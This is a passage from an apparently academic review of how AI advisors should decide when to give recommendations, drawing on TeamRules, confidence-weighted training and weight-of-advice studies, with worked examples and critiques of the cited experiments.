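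| Probability of acceptance (*p*) | Advice is worth giving if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | No advice is worth giving |

In the last row, even advice that is certain to be right has no net benefit, because nine times out of ten the person makes the effort to check it and then keeps the wrong answer.

If α is zero, *p* doesn't affect the decision, and the advisor should contradict the person whenever *q* is above 0.5. A low chance of acceptance is therefore a reason to withhold advice only if contradictions have a cost. The 2022 version of TeamRules, the method that Wolczynski and colleagues built on this framework, more crudely withheld advice whenever *p* was below 0.5. That rule blocks advice that is 95% likely to be right and 30% likely to be accepted, which is worth 0.27 before subtracting the cost of 0.1. It also allows advice that is 52%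 likely to be right and 90% likely to be accepted, which is worth less than 0.04.

### How TeamRules searches for advice

TeamRules gives its advice as if-then rules so experts can see the reason for each recommendation. A hypothetical rule might recommend diagnosing heart disease in patients over 60 with a certain type of chest pain. The system has one set of rules for each answer and gives no advice on cases that no rule covers. The confidence it displays is the rule's precision, which is the share of training cases covered by the rule where the recommendation is right.

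A standard rule-mining program first produces a pool of short candidate rules. The search starts with none of them in use, so that the person makes every decision alone, and then goes through 2,000 rounds of changes:

1. It picks a training case at random, favouring cases that add most to the team loss.
2. If a rule gives wrong advice on that case, or contradicts a person who is very unlikely to accept, the search removes or replaces the rule. Otherwise it adds a rule that recommends the right answer.
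3. It recalculates the team loss over all the training cases. The new rules come with different displayed confidences, so the acceptance probabilities change too.
4. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen. Early on, it also keeps some changes that raise the loss, so that it does not settle too soon on a mediocre set of rules.

This technique, called simulated annealing, doesn't need a gradient, so the flat stretches that stalled training in Bansal and colleagues' experiments are less of an obstacle. TeamRules also can't choose a confidence figure to persuade the expert, because it calculates the figure from the rule's record on the training data. It can only look for rules that are both useful and convincing, though searching many candidates tends to find some whose good record is partly luck.

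### Results with simulated experts

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules with simulated experts on 719 heart disease records, 8,001 loan records from the FICO challenge and 749 fictional employee records used to predict who would leave. Formulas generated the experts' decisions, their confidence and their responses to advice. The experts were more likely to accept advice when the advisor was more confident, and less likely when they were more confident themselves.

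Some of the simulated experts were right 60% of the time on one group, such as heart patients under 50, and 95% of the time on everyone else. Others were right on every case that was hard for a simple statistical model and on 60% of the cases that were easy for it. Experts of the second kind suit the method unusually well because they never need help where a model is weak.

The comparison included a standard advisor trained for standalone accuracy, which advises on every case, and versions of TeamRules with parts of the loss removed. The withholding rule shows what each removal does. The last column assumes that α is 0.1 and the expert accepts 20% of contradicting advice:

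| Advisor | Acceptance in its loss | Disagreement cost in its loss | Gives contradicting advice if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TeamRules | Estimated | α | *q* > 0.75 |
| Without acceptance | Always 1 | α | *q* > 0.55 |
| Without cost | Estimated | 0 | *q* > 0.5 |
| Without either | Always 1 | 0 | *q* > 0.5 |
| Standard | None | None | Always |

The two versions without a cost have the same threshold but learn different rules, because acceptance still affects which cases matter in training.

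The standard advisor harmed decisions the most. On the heart data, it was right 78% of the time and was paired with an expert who was right 83% of the time. It made the final decisions worse even when α, the amount the score subtracts for each contradiction, was zero. TeamRules, which used the same kind of rules, either helped that expert or avoided the losses that the other advisors caused. It mostly stopped giving advice when α was above 0.6. Part of its lead at high values of α follows from the setup, because some of the other advisors were trained as if α were zero.

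One case study simulates an overconfident cardiologist, based on evidence that doctors miss heart failure more often in women than in men. The doctor is right for 90% of men and 60% of women but is 97.5% confident about everyone, and α is 0.1. Most of the patients were men, but 65% of TeamRules' advice was about women. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept this advice as the standard advisor's advice about women, because it came with higher confidence. The version without the acceptance model also gave accurate advice about women, but the doctor rejected more of it. When Wolczynski and colleagues lowered the doctor's confidence about women to 60%, TeamRules gave more advice with lower confidence, and every advisor became more useful.

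A second case study sets α to zero, which removes the built-in advantage, and counts a missed disease as three times the loss of a false alarm. Advice to diagnose the disease now reduces the loss by 3 if it corrects a miss and adds 1 if it causes a false alarm, so it is worth giving when 3*q* > 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 25%. Almost all the advice TeamRules gave was to diagnose the disease. It reduced the loss by 0.122 per patient, compared with 0.002 for the standard advisor, even though it increased the number of wrong decisions by about 18%.

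In this case, when TeamRules contradicted the doctor, it displayed an average confidence of 87% but was right only 35% of the time. It was right 47% of the time for younger patients, and the advice helped. For older patients, its accuracy fell to 15%, below the 25% needed, and the advice did slight harm. Confidence exceeded accuracy because a rule's precision counts all the cases it covers, including those where the doctor agrees, while a contradiction arises only when the doctor, who is usually right, disagrees with the rule.

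Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients an 80% probability of disease, and 800 of them are ill. A doctor who is right 90% of the time, whether or not a patient is ill, will call 80 of the ill patients healthy, along with 180 of the 200 healthy ones. Only 80 of those 260 patients are ill, so *q* is 31%, not 80%. When TeamRules decides whether to withhold advice, it estimates *q* without using the doctor's opinion, only the patient's data, which may be why it kept giving bad advice about older patients. The rule search does use the doctor's recorded decisions, which limits the harm. A real doctor might also notice how often advice that confidently contradicted them was wrong and stop accepting it, but the simulated doctors do not learn.

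### When rejecting is easier than solving

In these tests, the researchers chose the value of α. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, measured how long professionals took to correct an AI's work. Their 78 data annotators drew boxes around every face in 30-second videos so that software could blur the faces. Missing a face is worse here than drawing an unnecessary box, because one unblurred frame can identify a person throughout the video.

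A third of the annotators worked by hand. Another third started from boxes drawn by a "restrained" AI, which used only face detections with a confidence of at least 0.8. The rest started from boxes drawn by a "zealous" AI, which considered any detection above 0.01. The table gives average results for the first 24 videos. The F1 score combines precision and recall. Precision here is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of faces that have a box.

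| | By hand | Restrained AI | Zealous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the AI alone | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 score after human work | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Hours per video | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The AI with the lower score helped annotators more. Those who worked with it finished 20% sooner than those with the restrained AI, reached practically the same F1 score and had higher recall. They saved time on videos where they had to follow two or more faces at once. With about one face in view, the three groups took similar times.

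Xu and colleagues explain the result by how much work each action takes. A correct box needs no action, and an annotator can delete a false one from the whole video with two clicks. If the AI misses a face, the annotator has to draw the box and adjust it through many frames. A suggestion with probability *q* of being correct therefore saves time on average if *q* × (time to draw) is more than (1 − *q*) × (time to delete). If drawing takes nine times as long as deleting, a suggestion is worth making when it is more than 10% likely to be correct.

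Neither λ nor α describes this annotation job well. In the threshold model, someone who rejects a recommendation must then solve the case, but an annotator who deletes a false box is done with it. In the REV-AI loss, withholding advice carries no penalty, but here it makes more work for the annotator, who has to find the face and draw the box.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of suggestions, because the two AIs shared a face detector but used different trackers (the software that links boxes from frame to frame). The restrained AI had a standard tracker made for automatic use, while Xu and colleagues designed the zealous AI's tracker after watching annotators. They had seen that a small fraction of bad suggestions, such as tiny, duplicate or short-lived boxes, took up most of the correction time, and their tracker removed duplicates and short-lived boxes.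 Removing these may account for some of the time saved. Xu and colleagues also excluded 15% of the completed videos from the timing analysis, mostly because the annotation tool's timer was unreliable.

The AI also affected the annotators' later work without it. All the annotators then annotated 12 more videos by hand, and those who had worked with the restrained AI were slower than both other groups. The slowdown came mainly from the novices. The experienced annotators in that group kept their speed but had lower recall than those who had worked with the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that two or three weeks with an AI that missed faces had lowered the annotators' standard for acceptable work. A cost attached to each recommendation doesn't account for this kind of effect.

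### Advice that people can check

The threshold model leaves out quick checks, and adding one changes which advice is useful. For the same perfectly accurate user, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, suppose a check lowers the payoff by 0.1 and reliably shows whether the recommendation is right. If the recommendation is wrong, the user still has to solve the case, because there are several other possible answers. Checking is then worth *q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) − 0.1, where *q* is both the AI's confidence and the probability that its recommendation is right.

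| AI's confidence | Value of accepting | Value of checking | Value of solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Checking is the best choice at any confidence between 0.2 and about 0.93. A user who can't check would ignore all advice below 0.75. An advisor trained for that user gets no credit for a recommendation at 0.4, though it would help someone who can check it.

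*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how people respond to the effort of checking advice. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the exit it recommended. The other half also saw its route highlighted, which passed through a wall when the recommendation was wrong. The study measured overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted.

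In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted an effect in medium mazes too. The result still fits their account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A highlighted route saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but it saves a long search in a large one. In further experiments, routes that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned more money.

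Most explanations don't make checking this easy. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the recommendation. A common kind shows which facts influenced the AI most, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of reoffending. This describes how the AI reached its answer but does little to help the person judge whether the answer is right.

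The paper sorts 29 results from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let the person check its advice. In all five where it did, including the maze experiments, the person and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they did better together in only three, and in those three they did equally well without the explanation. This pattern comes from the paper's own classification of very different tasks, not from an experiment that varied only whether people could check the advice.

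Even a very poor AI can help if people can check its answers perfectly, without time or effort. Fok gives the example of a person who identifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that identifies 10%. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and their errors are unrelated, the person accepts the AI's answer for that 10% of images and correctly identifies 80% of the rest, for a total of 82%.

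However, a check can often confirm advice without being able to refute it. If a highlighted route through a maze reaches the recommended exit, the recommendation is right. If the route goes through a wall, the exit may still be right, because another route may lead there, and the person still has to solve the maze. Wrong advice can therefore take much more effort to deal with than right advice, even when both take the same time to check.

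### Whether one constant is enough

If some contradictions take much more effort to resolve than others, using a single value of α leads to bad decisions about when to withhold advice, even if that value is an accurate average. Suppose that four in five contradictions are easy to resolve, with an α of 0.05, and the fifth is hard, with an α of 0.3. The average is 0.1, so at an acceptance probability of 0.4 the advisor gives advice if *q* is above 0.625. But the easy contradictions are worth making from about 0.56, and the hard ones only from 0.875. An advisor that uses the average therefore withholds some easy contradictions that would be worth making and makes some hard ones that aren't worth the effort.

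A developer could fix this fairly simply by replacing α with an estimate for each case. The estimate needs better data than a record of how long people took, because difficult cases take longer anyway. In the German screening programme, for example, the longer reading times in the alert category don't show how much time an alert adds, because the software puts only the most suspicious images in that category. A fair measurement would compare similar examinations with and without the alert.

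The maze experiments point to a harder problem, which is that the effort of checking advice also affects whether people check it. When participants saw only a recommendation, they accepted more wrong ones in medium mazes than in small ones. More of them seem to have skipped checking because it took more effort. The REV-AI loss, however, adds the same penalty, α, for every contradiction, whether the person reconsiders the case carefully or gives in.

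For example, a developer who moves an advisor to a harder task might raise α from 0.1 to 0.2 and leave *p* at 0.4, so that the advisor gives advice only when *q* is above 0.75. If people respond to the harder task by accepting 80% of contradictions unchecked, they spend almost no effort and both numbers are wrong. By the withholding rule, the advisor should then contradict them whenever *q* is much above 0.5, because doing so takes them hardly any effort. But each wrong contradiction is now twice as likely to become a wrong decision. The maze participants saw the advice before they had an answer of their own, so experts who have already recorded a judgement may accept contradictions less readily. To find out, a developer would have to measure effort and acceptance together in the same people and on the same task, because a change in one can change the other.

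## A user who accepts when unsure of their own judgement

A simpler acceptance model leaves out effort and assumes that people decide whether to accept advice based only on how sure they are of their own answer. Mahmood and colleagues represent the person's self-confidence on each case as a number *C* between 0 and 1. The person follows the AI if *C* is at or below a threshold τ, and otherwise keeps their own answer. Under this rule, people reject help on cases where they are certain but wrong.

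*Give Weight to Human Reactions* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2023), an earlier workshop version of the work, bases the rule on evidence that people's confidence in themselves affects acceptance more than their confidence in the AI does. The user in Bansal and colleagues' model, by contrast, reacts only to the AI's confidence.

### From confidence to training weights

Suppose the developer knows τ. The team loss then splits into two sums, one for the cases where the person keeps their own answer and one for the cases where they take the AI's:

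**team loss = [ sum of loss(*h*, *y*) where *C* > τ + sum of loss(*m*, *y*) where *C* ≤ τ ] ÷ number of cases**

Training the AI can't change the first sum, so the developer minimises the second. This gives a weight of 1 to every training case where the person is unsure enough to accept and a weight of 0 to the rest. With τ at 0.75, a case at *C* = 0.74 gets a weight of 1 and a case at *C* = 0.76 gets a weight of 0.

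Usually the developer doesn't know τ, and it differs between people and from one occasion to the next. Suppose instead that the person draws a new τ for each case from a known distribution, and let *F*(*C*) be the probability that τ is below *C*. The person then keeps their own answer with probability *F*(*C*) and accepts with probability 1 − *F*(*C*), so the expected loss on one case is

***F*(*C*) × loss(*h*, *y*) + (1 − *F*(*C*)) × loss(*m*, *y*)**

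Again, the first term doesn't depend on the AI, and the best weight for the case is 1 − *F*(*C*). The loss here is the general team loss with acceptance probability *p* = 1 − *F*(*C*) and no penalty for effort.

If τ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, *F*(*C*) is *C*, and the weight is 1 − *C*. A case at *C* = 0.6 gets a weight of 0.4 and a case at *C* = 0.9 gets 0.1, so the first counts four times as much in training. In a yes-or-no decision, confidence can't sensibly fall below 0.5. If τ is uniform between 0.5 and 1, the weights double to 0.8 and 0.2, but only their ratio matters, and it is still four to one.

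A developer who knows nothing about τ can still order the weights. A user who accepts advice when they are 90% sure of their own judgement would, with the same threshold, also accept it when they are 60% sure. A case where the user is less confident should therefore never get a lower weight than one where they are more confident.

Developers can train with these weights by ordinary methods because the weights don't depend on the model being trained. The developer calculates each weight once, before training, and multiplies the usual loss for that case by it. The case at *C* = 0.6 therefore affects training from the first step, even while the model's prediction for it is still uncertain, which is where training stalled under Bansal and colleagues' rule. Exaggerated confidence doesn't lower the model's expected loss, as long as the developer uses a proper loss such as log-loss. The method also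 doesn't need gradients. Mahmood and colleagues used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, in their simulations.

As with any team loss, the weights matter only if the model has to give up accuracy on some cases to gain it on others.

### Overlapping strengths and misplaced confidence

Mahmood and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 invented college applicants, each with a grade average and a test score. Three quarters belonged to a privileged group. The test score was a better guide to the right decision than grades for this group, but a worse one for the other applicants. A standard model is more accurate for the privileged group because most of the data comes from that group.

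One simulation varied which group of applicants the human admissions officers judged better, and was designed to keep the officers' overall accuracy about the same. When the officers, like the standard model, were better at judging privileged applicants, reweighting improved the team's decisions considerably. When the officers were better at judging the other group, the gain was much smaller, because the standard model was already strong where the officers were unsure and reweighting produced a similar model. A developer can check for this before retraining by measuring the standard model's accuracy on the cases where people are least confident.

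Another simulation varied how well the officers' confidence matched their accuracy. The officers were right about 90% of privileged applicants and 60% of the others, but some were underconfident about the first group or overconfident about the second. Mahmood and colleagues compared weights based on the officers' confidence, 1 − *C*, with weights based on their true accuracy, 1 − accuracy. The confidence weights led to better team decisions, especially when confidence was badly calibrated. They also did better than the standard model at every level of calibration, though the differences were at most a few percentage points.

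It may seem odd to ignore a person's actual accuracy, since that shows where they need help. But the AI can only help or harm where the person accepts its advice. Suppose half the cases make a person overconfident (60% right, 90% sure) and half make them underconfident (90% right, 60% sure). With τ uniform between 0 and 1, they accept 10% of recommendations on the first kind and 40% on the second. Two models are each right 80% of the time overall:

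| | Model favoured by accuracy weights | Model favoured by confidence weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy, overconfident cases | 90% | 70% |
| AI accuracy, underconfident cases | 70% | 90% |
| Team accuracy, overconfident cases | 63% | 61% |
| Team accuracy, underconfident cases | 82% | 90% |
| Team accuracy overall | 72.5% | 75.5% |

Without advice, the person is right 75% of the time. The model chosen for the person's weaknesses makes them worse, because they mostly ignore it where they need help and follow it where they were already doing well. The other model helps only slightly, and the person is still wrong on 39% of the cases they feel sure about. Confidence weighting makes the best use of when people accept advice, but it doesn't correct their overconfidence.

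### The experiment with dogs and petrol pumps

Mahmood and colleagues then tested the method with people. They built WoofNette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes. Five were objects that are easy to recognise (churches, garbage trucks, petrol pumps, golf balls and parachutes), and five were dog breeds that people confuse, such as Australian and Border terriers.

Mahmood and colleagues needed a value of *C* for every training image to train the reweighted model. In a pilot study, 206 crowdworkers classified images from a set of 500 without AI help, giving about nine answers per image. The researchers used the share of workers who chose the most popular answer as a stand-in for confidence. They then trained a network to predict this share for the other images and set each weight to 1 minus the prediction.

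Agreement between people is an imperfect stand-in for confidence. If five people are certain that a dog is one breed and four are certain that it is another, agreement is only 56%. If nine hesitant people make the same guess, the image counts as one where people are fully confident. Agreement also describes a group, so it can't capture one participant's knowledge of terriers.

A fully trained network would have been so accurate on these images that people could have added little. Mahmood and colleagues therefore stopped training each model at 65% accuracy, close to what people achieved alone. The experiment thus represents tasks where an AI can't do much better than people, although on this task a developer could have trained the standard model for longer. In further simulations with other stopping points, the reweighted model still produced the better team, but by varying amounts.

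The main experiment had 130 participants after Mahmood and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks. Each classified 18 images with help from either the standard model or the reweighted one. The human-only figures below come from the pilot study, which used different images. The last two rows before the total split the images by predicted confidence instead of by class.

| Images | Human alone | Standard AI | Reweighted AI | Team with standard AI | Team with reweighted AI |
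|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| High confidence | 72% | 85% | 64% | 81% | 85% |
| Low confidence | 47% | 61% | 70% | 57% | 65% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

Participants were right 75% of the time with the reweighted AI and 68% of the time with the standard AI, even though the reweighted AI was less accurate on its own. If they had accepted everything the standard AI recommended, they would have been right 73% of the time. That would have reduced the reweighted AI's advantage from seven points to two, but a developer who can't control what people accept can't enforce such a policy.

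Mahmood and colleagues mark the rise from 82% to 86% for objects as significant at *p* < 0.001 in their table but call it insignificant in their text. The text appears to be right. Participants classified 1,144 images of objects, and if each group classified half of them, a standard test for the difference between two proportions gives *p* of about 0.06. The rise would have to be about seven points to reach 0.001. The same test gives about 0.07 for the high-confidence images, which the table also marks as significant at *p* < 0.001. It gives about 0.002 for the dogs and 0.0002 overall, so the main result remains significant. All these values are probably somewhat too low, because the test treats each participant's 18 answers as unrelated.

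About 30% of the overall gain came from the objects. The threshold rule explains the gain on dogs, where the reweighted AI was better and people were unsure. It doesn't easily explain why people did better on objects with an AI that was right 63% of the time than with one that was right 86%. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that some images of easy objects are hard, and that the reweighted AI helped with those. But when they split the images by predicted confidence, the same pattern appeared in the high-confidence half. The four-point gain on objects may be due to chance, and without it the overall gain would be between four and five points.

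### If people follow the bad advice

The reweighted AI gave wrong advice on 37% of the objects, compared with 14% for the standard AI. Under the threshold rule, the extra errors do not make people less accurate, because people who recognise a golf ball ignore an AI that calls it a parachute. The participants seem to have mostly ignored such advice, since they were right about 86% of objects.

If they had accepted every recommendation, the ranking would have reversed, with 67% for the reweighted AI and 73% for the standard one. Between these extremes, the result depends on how much more readily people accept advice about dogs than about objects. The reweighted AI is 10 points better on dogs and 23 points worse on objects. With equal numbers of each, and acceptance unrelated to whether the advice is right, it is the better advisor only if people accept advice about dogs more than 2.3 times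 as often as advice about objects. For example, if they accept 70% of recommendations about dogs, the reweighted AI is better only if they accept no more than about 30% of those about objects.

People will probably meet that condition when the mistakes are as obvious as a misidentified golf ball, but they may not when they are tired or when a wrong recommendation looks plausible. In the setting that Mahmood and colleagues describe, people also see the recommendation before they decide, whereas the pilot measured agreement among people who saw no recommendation. Someone who sees "benign" beside a scan may never form the confident judgement that was supposed to protect them, and Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists accepted more wrong advice when the recommendation came first.

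A developer can allow for this in the weights. If people accept without consulting their own judgement in a fifth of cases, and otherwise follow the threshold rule with τ uniform, the probability of acceptance is 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *C*). This is 0.52 at *C* = 0.6 and 0.28 at *C* = 0.9, so the first case counts less than twice as much as the second, instead of four times. The resulting advisor would be less specialised and less dangerous to someone who isn't paying attention, but it would lose some of the gain if people do follow the original rule.

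### When contradiction costs trust

Bad advice might do harm even if people ignore it. Amin and colleagues (2026), two of whom also developed the confidence weights, keep the threshold but add the loss of trust that comes from contradicting people who feel sure. When people are unsure, they now accept with probability

***r* = 1 − the share of confident cases where the AI contradicts them**

If the AI is better than the person on the unsure cases, each contradiction on a confident case lowers the team's accuracy on the unsure ones, whether or not the contradiction is correct. On the dog images, people were wrong 54% of the time and the reweighted AI 29%, so ten more percentage points of contradiction on objects would lower team accuracy on dogs by 0.1 × 25, or 2.5 points. The loss grows as the AI gets better on the unsure cases, because people then miss more correct answers by ignoring it.

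This rule lacks the main practical advantage of confidence weighting because acceptance again depends on the model being trained, and the loss contains a product of two quantities that both change during training. The rule also trains the model to agree with people where they feel sure, even when they are wrong, and to be accurate where they feel unsure. These goals can conflict.

Amin and colleagues prove that the conflict can become severe for logistic regression. If the two goals require opposite changes to a single model's parameters, then as the model approaches the best possible imitation of people on confident cases, each further gain in agreement reduces its accuracy on the unsure cases more than the last. They conclude that one model is not enough. This is true of a model that can only draw a straight line between two groups, but a sufficiently flexible network could learn to imitate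 people on objects and classify dogs accurately, so the proof doesn't apply to advisors in general.

The 2024 experiment allows a rough check of the trust rule, although it wasn't designed as one. If errors by people and AI were unrelated, the reweighted AI contradicted participants on nearly half the objects and the standard AI on about a quarter. Under the trust rule, acceptance on dogs should then have been about 75% with the standard AI and 55% with the reweighted one. The actual rates can be estimated from how far the team's accuracy rose from the human level toward the AI's. With the standard AI, participants gained 9 of a possible 15 points on dogs, which suggests 60% acceptance. With the reweighted AI, they gained 18 of a possible 25, which suggests 72%. These estimates are imprecise, and 18 images may be too few for trust to decline, but they show no sign that people who saw a lot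 of bad advice about objects stopped accepting advice about dogs.

### Switching between two advisors

Amin and colleagues address the conflict by training two models and showing people the recommendation of one or the other. The "aligned" model learns to reproduce people's own answers, with most weight on the cases where they are confident. The "complementary" model learns the right answers, with most weight on the cases where people are unsure. Ideally, the choice between models would depend on how sure the person is. Since that usually isn't known, the system shows the recommendation of whichever model is more confident.

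They prove that, under certain conditions, this shortcut does almost as well as knowing the person's confidence. One condition is that the aligned model is always more confident than the other model when the person feels sure, which assumes much of what the shortcut needs to achieve. In simulations with the college applicants, the two-model system improved most on a single model when the two specialists differed greatly, when people were accurate on their confident cases, and when confident and unsure cases were about equally common. The gain shrank as the system put more applicants in the wrong group.

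They then returned to WoofNette. Real people supplied the patterns of error and agreement, but the decisions in this test were simulated using the trust rule and a threshold drawn between 0.6 and 0.8. Working alone, the simulated person was right 65.1% of the time.

| Advisor | AI accuracy | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
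| Single model trained on the new team loss | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, person's confidence known | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Two models, shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The aligned model on its own made the simulated people perform worse than they did without help. Because it agreed with them about objects, they often accepted its recommendations, and so followed its poor advice about dogs. The complementary model improved on the standard one by only 0.8 points here, compared with seven points in the experiment with real participants. The trust rule may be one reason, since it penalises an advisor for being wrong about objects even when people ignore its advice.

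The two-model system did best, but much of its lead may be unrelated to trust. Alone, it was nearly 13 points more accurate than the standard AI. Amin and colleagues again stopped training when a model reached about 65% accuracy, which they measured for each specialist across all ten classes. A specialist can stay under that limit while being very good on half the images and poor on the rest, and a system that switches between two such specialists can use each one on the images it handles well. The standard model had no comparable way around the limit. A fairer comparison would use a standard model that matched the pair's accuracy of about 83%. In the simulation, adding the person also made the results less accurate than those of the two-model system alone.

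Another drawback of the aligned model is that it agrees with mistakes people might have corrected, since real people sometimes reconsider answers they feel sure of. This harm doesn't appear under the trust rule, which assumes that people who feel sure never change their answer. In the pilot study, people were wrong about 14% of objects. If an accurate AI contradicted every one of those mistakes and people accepted half of the corrections, the error rate would fall to 7%, whereas it would stay at 14% with an advisor that repeated their answers.

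## People who move part of the way towards advice

The acceptance models so far let a person either accept a recommendation or keep their own answer. That suits a decision such as whether to call a patient back, but many recommendations are numbers, such as a sales forecast or a price. A manager who expected to sell 80 units can respond to a forecast of 100 by planning for 86. Psychologists describe this response by the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

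**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

In a sample question from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), a person guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then sees another student's guess of 1830. If they settle on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27. Ignoring the advice would give it a weight of 0, and adopting it fully would give it 1. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have produced the correct year.

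Over many questions, the best weight to give advice depends on how good the advice is, though nobody can know the best weight for a single question in advance. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5 (a simple average) when both are equally accurate, and 0.8 when the advisor's typical error is half the person's. Egocentric discounting is the tendency to give one's own estimate more weight than equally good advice.

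### How far people move

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgement task, then stopped giving feedback and offered advice instead. According to Yaniv, participants moved about 20–30% of the way towards the advice. They took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, but even experienced participants took some from novices. The experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility. If so, how far people move towards advice depends on more than who they think is right.

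In Yaniv's first study, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, then answered again after seeing an estimate drawn at random from those of 50 earlier students. They earned a bonus for accuracy. The advisors were about as accurate as the participants, but participants gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27. Even so, their average error fell from 56 years to 45. Yaniv later calculated that the best weights would have averaged 0.44, but raising every weight by the missing 0.17 would have reduced the errors by only a few per cent more. When advisors are no better than the people they advise, most of the benefit seems to come from considering a second opinion at all.

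*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.48 when the description of the advisor suggested high-quality advice, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested low quality. The participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. The true average may be lower, because Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias and because researchers usually count a move away from the advice as a weight of zero.

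A developer can't assume this average will apply in a new setting. Almost none of the variation between results came from sampling error, and the variances that Bailey and colleagues report imply that the average weight has a standard deviation of about 0.16 across experimental conditions. If those averages follow a bell curve, the average in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.71.

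### Expertise and distance

Yaniv also split his participants by the accuracy of their first answers. In the first study, the more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33, so people had some sense of how much they knew.

His second study, with 48 students, varied how far the advice was from the participant's own answer. For each question, a computer sorted 120 earlier estimates by their distance from that answer and chose one that was near, intermediate or far. On average, the near estimates were 24 years from the participant's answer, the intermediate ones 50 and the far ones 94.

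| Weight of advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate participants | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less accurate participants | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The more accurate participants gave distant advice about half the weight of near advice, while the others showed no clear pattern. In a third study, with 76 students, the computer made up the advice by raising or lowering the participant's answer by a fixed number of years. This time the weight fell with distance in both groups, from 0.31 to 0.23 and from 0.38 to 0.30. Half of the advice pointed away from the correct answer. Participants gave that half only a little less weight than the rest, so their average error hardly changed.

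People can also give little weight to advice because it is close to their own estimate. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated distances between European capitals. The participants discounted advice that was very similar to their own estimate, as well as advice that was very different.

### Advice from a person or an AI

The advisors in Yaniv's studies were other students. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested whether people treat the same number differently when they think an algorithm produced it. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from other participants, and others read that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses.

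| Task | Participants | Weight, advice labelled human | Weight, advice labelled algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the man's weight, with one person as the human advisor | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The algorithm's advice influenced participants more than a stranger's every time, but they still underused it in favor of their own estimates. The man weighed 164 pounds, so adopting the algorithm's advice would have made them almost exactly right, yet on average they moved no more than halfway towards it.

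Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the romantic attraction experiment. The researchers expected, on average, that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but people gave it about 0.12 less. A developer who bases an acceptance model on expert opinion could therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong. Professional users may also respond differently from lay participants. In a later experiment, people who made forecasts for a living relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

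The preference for algorithms also depends on the task. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people identical advice labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Participants changed their answers more often with the AI label when they dated paintings, recognised cities or guessed incomes, and more often with the human label when they judged whether a comment was sarcastic. This matched their beliefs, since 80% of those in the sarcasm experiment thought people were better at it. But those who changed their answer moved about equally far with either label, so Vodrahalli and colleagues model whether people use advice separately from how much of it they use.

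More recent studies have not found a single response to AI. An experiment presented at the same symposium as *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) tested algorithmic advice and advice that combined people with algorithms, and it too found appreciation instead of aversion. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggestions, presented as an AI's, for emissions figures in company reports. People sceptical of AI caught more of the errors, enthusiasts accepted more wrong suggestions, and these attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Participants could only keep or correct a suggestion, so the study doesn't give a weight of advice. It suggests that two users of the same system may respond very differently even if they are alike in age and education.

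### Why people discount advice

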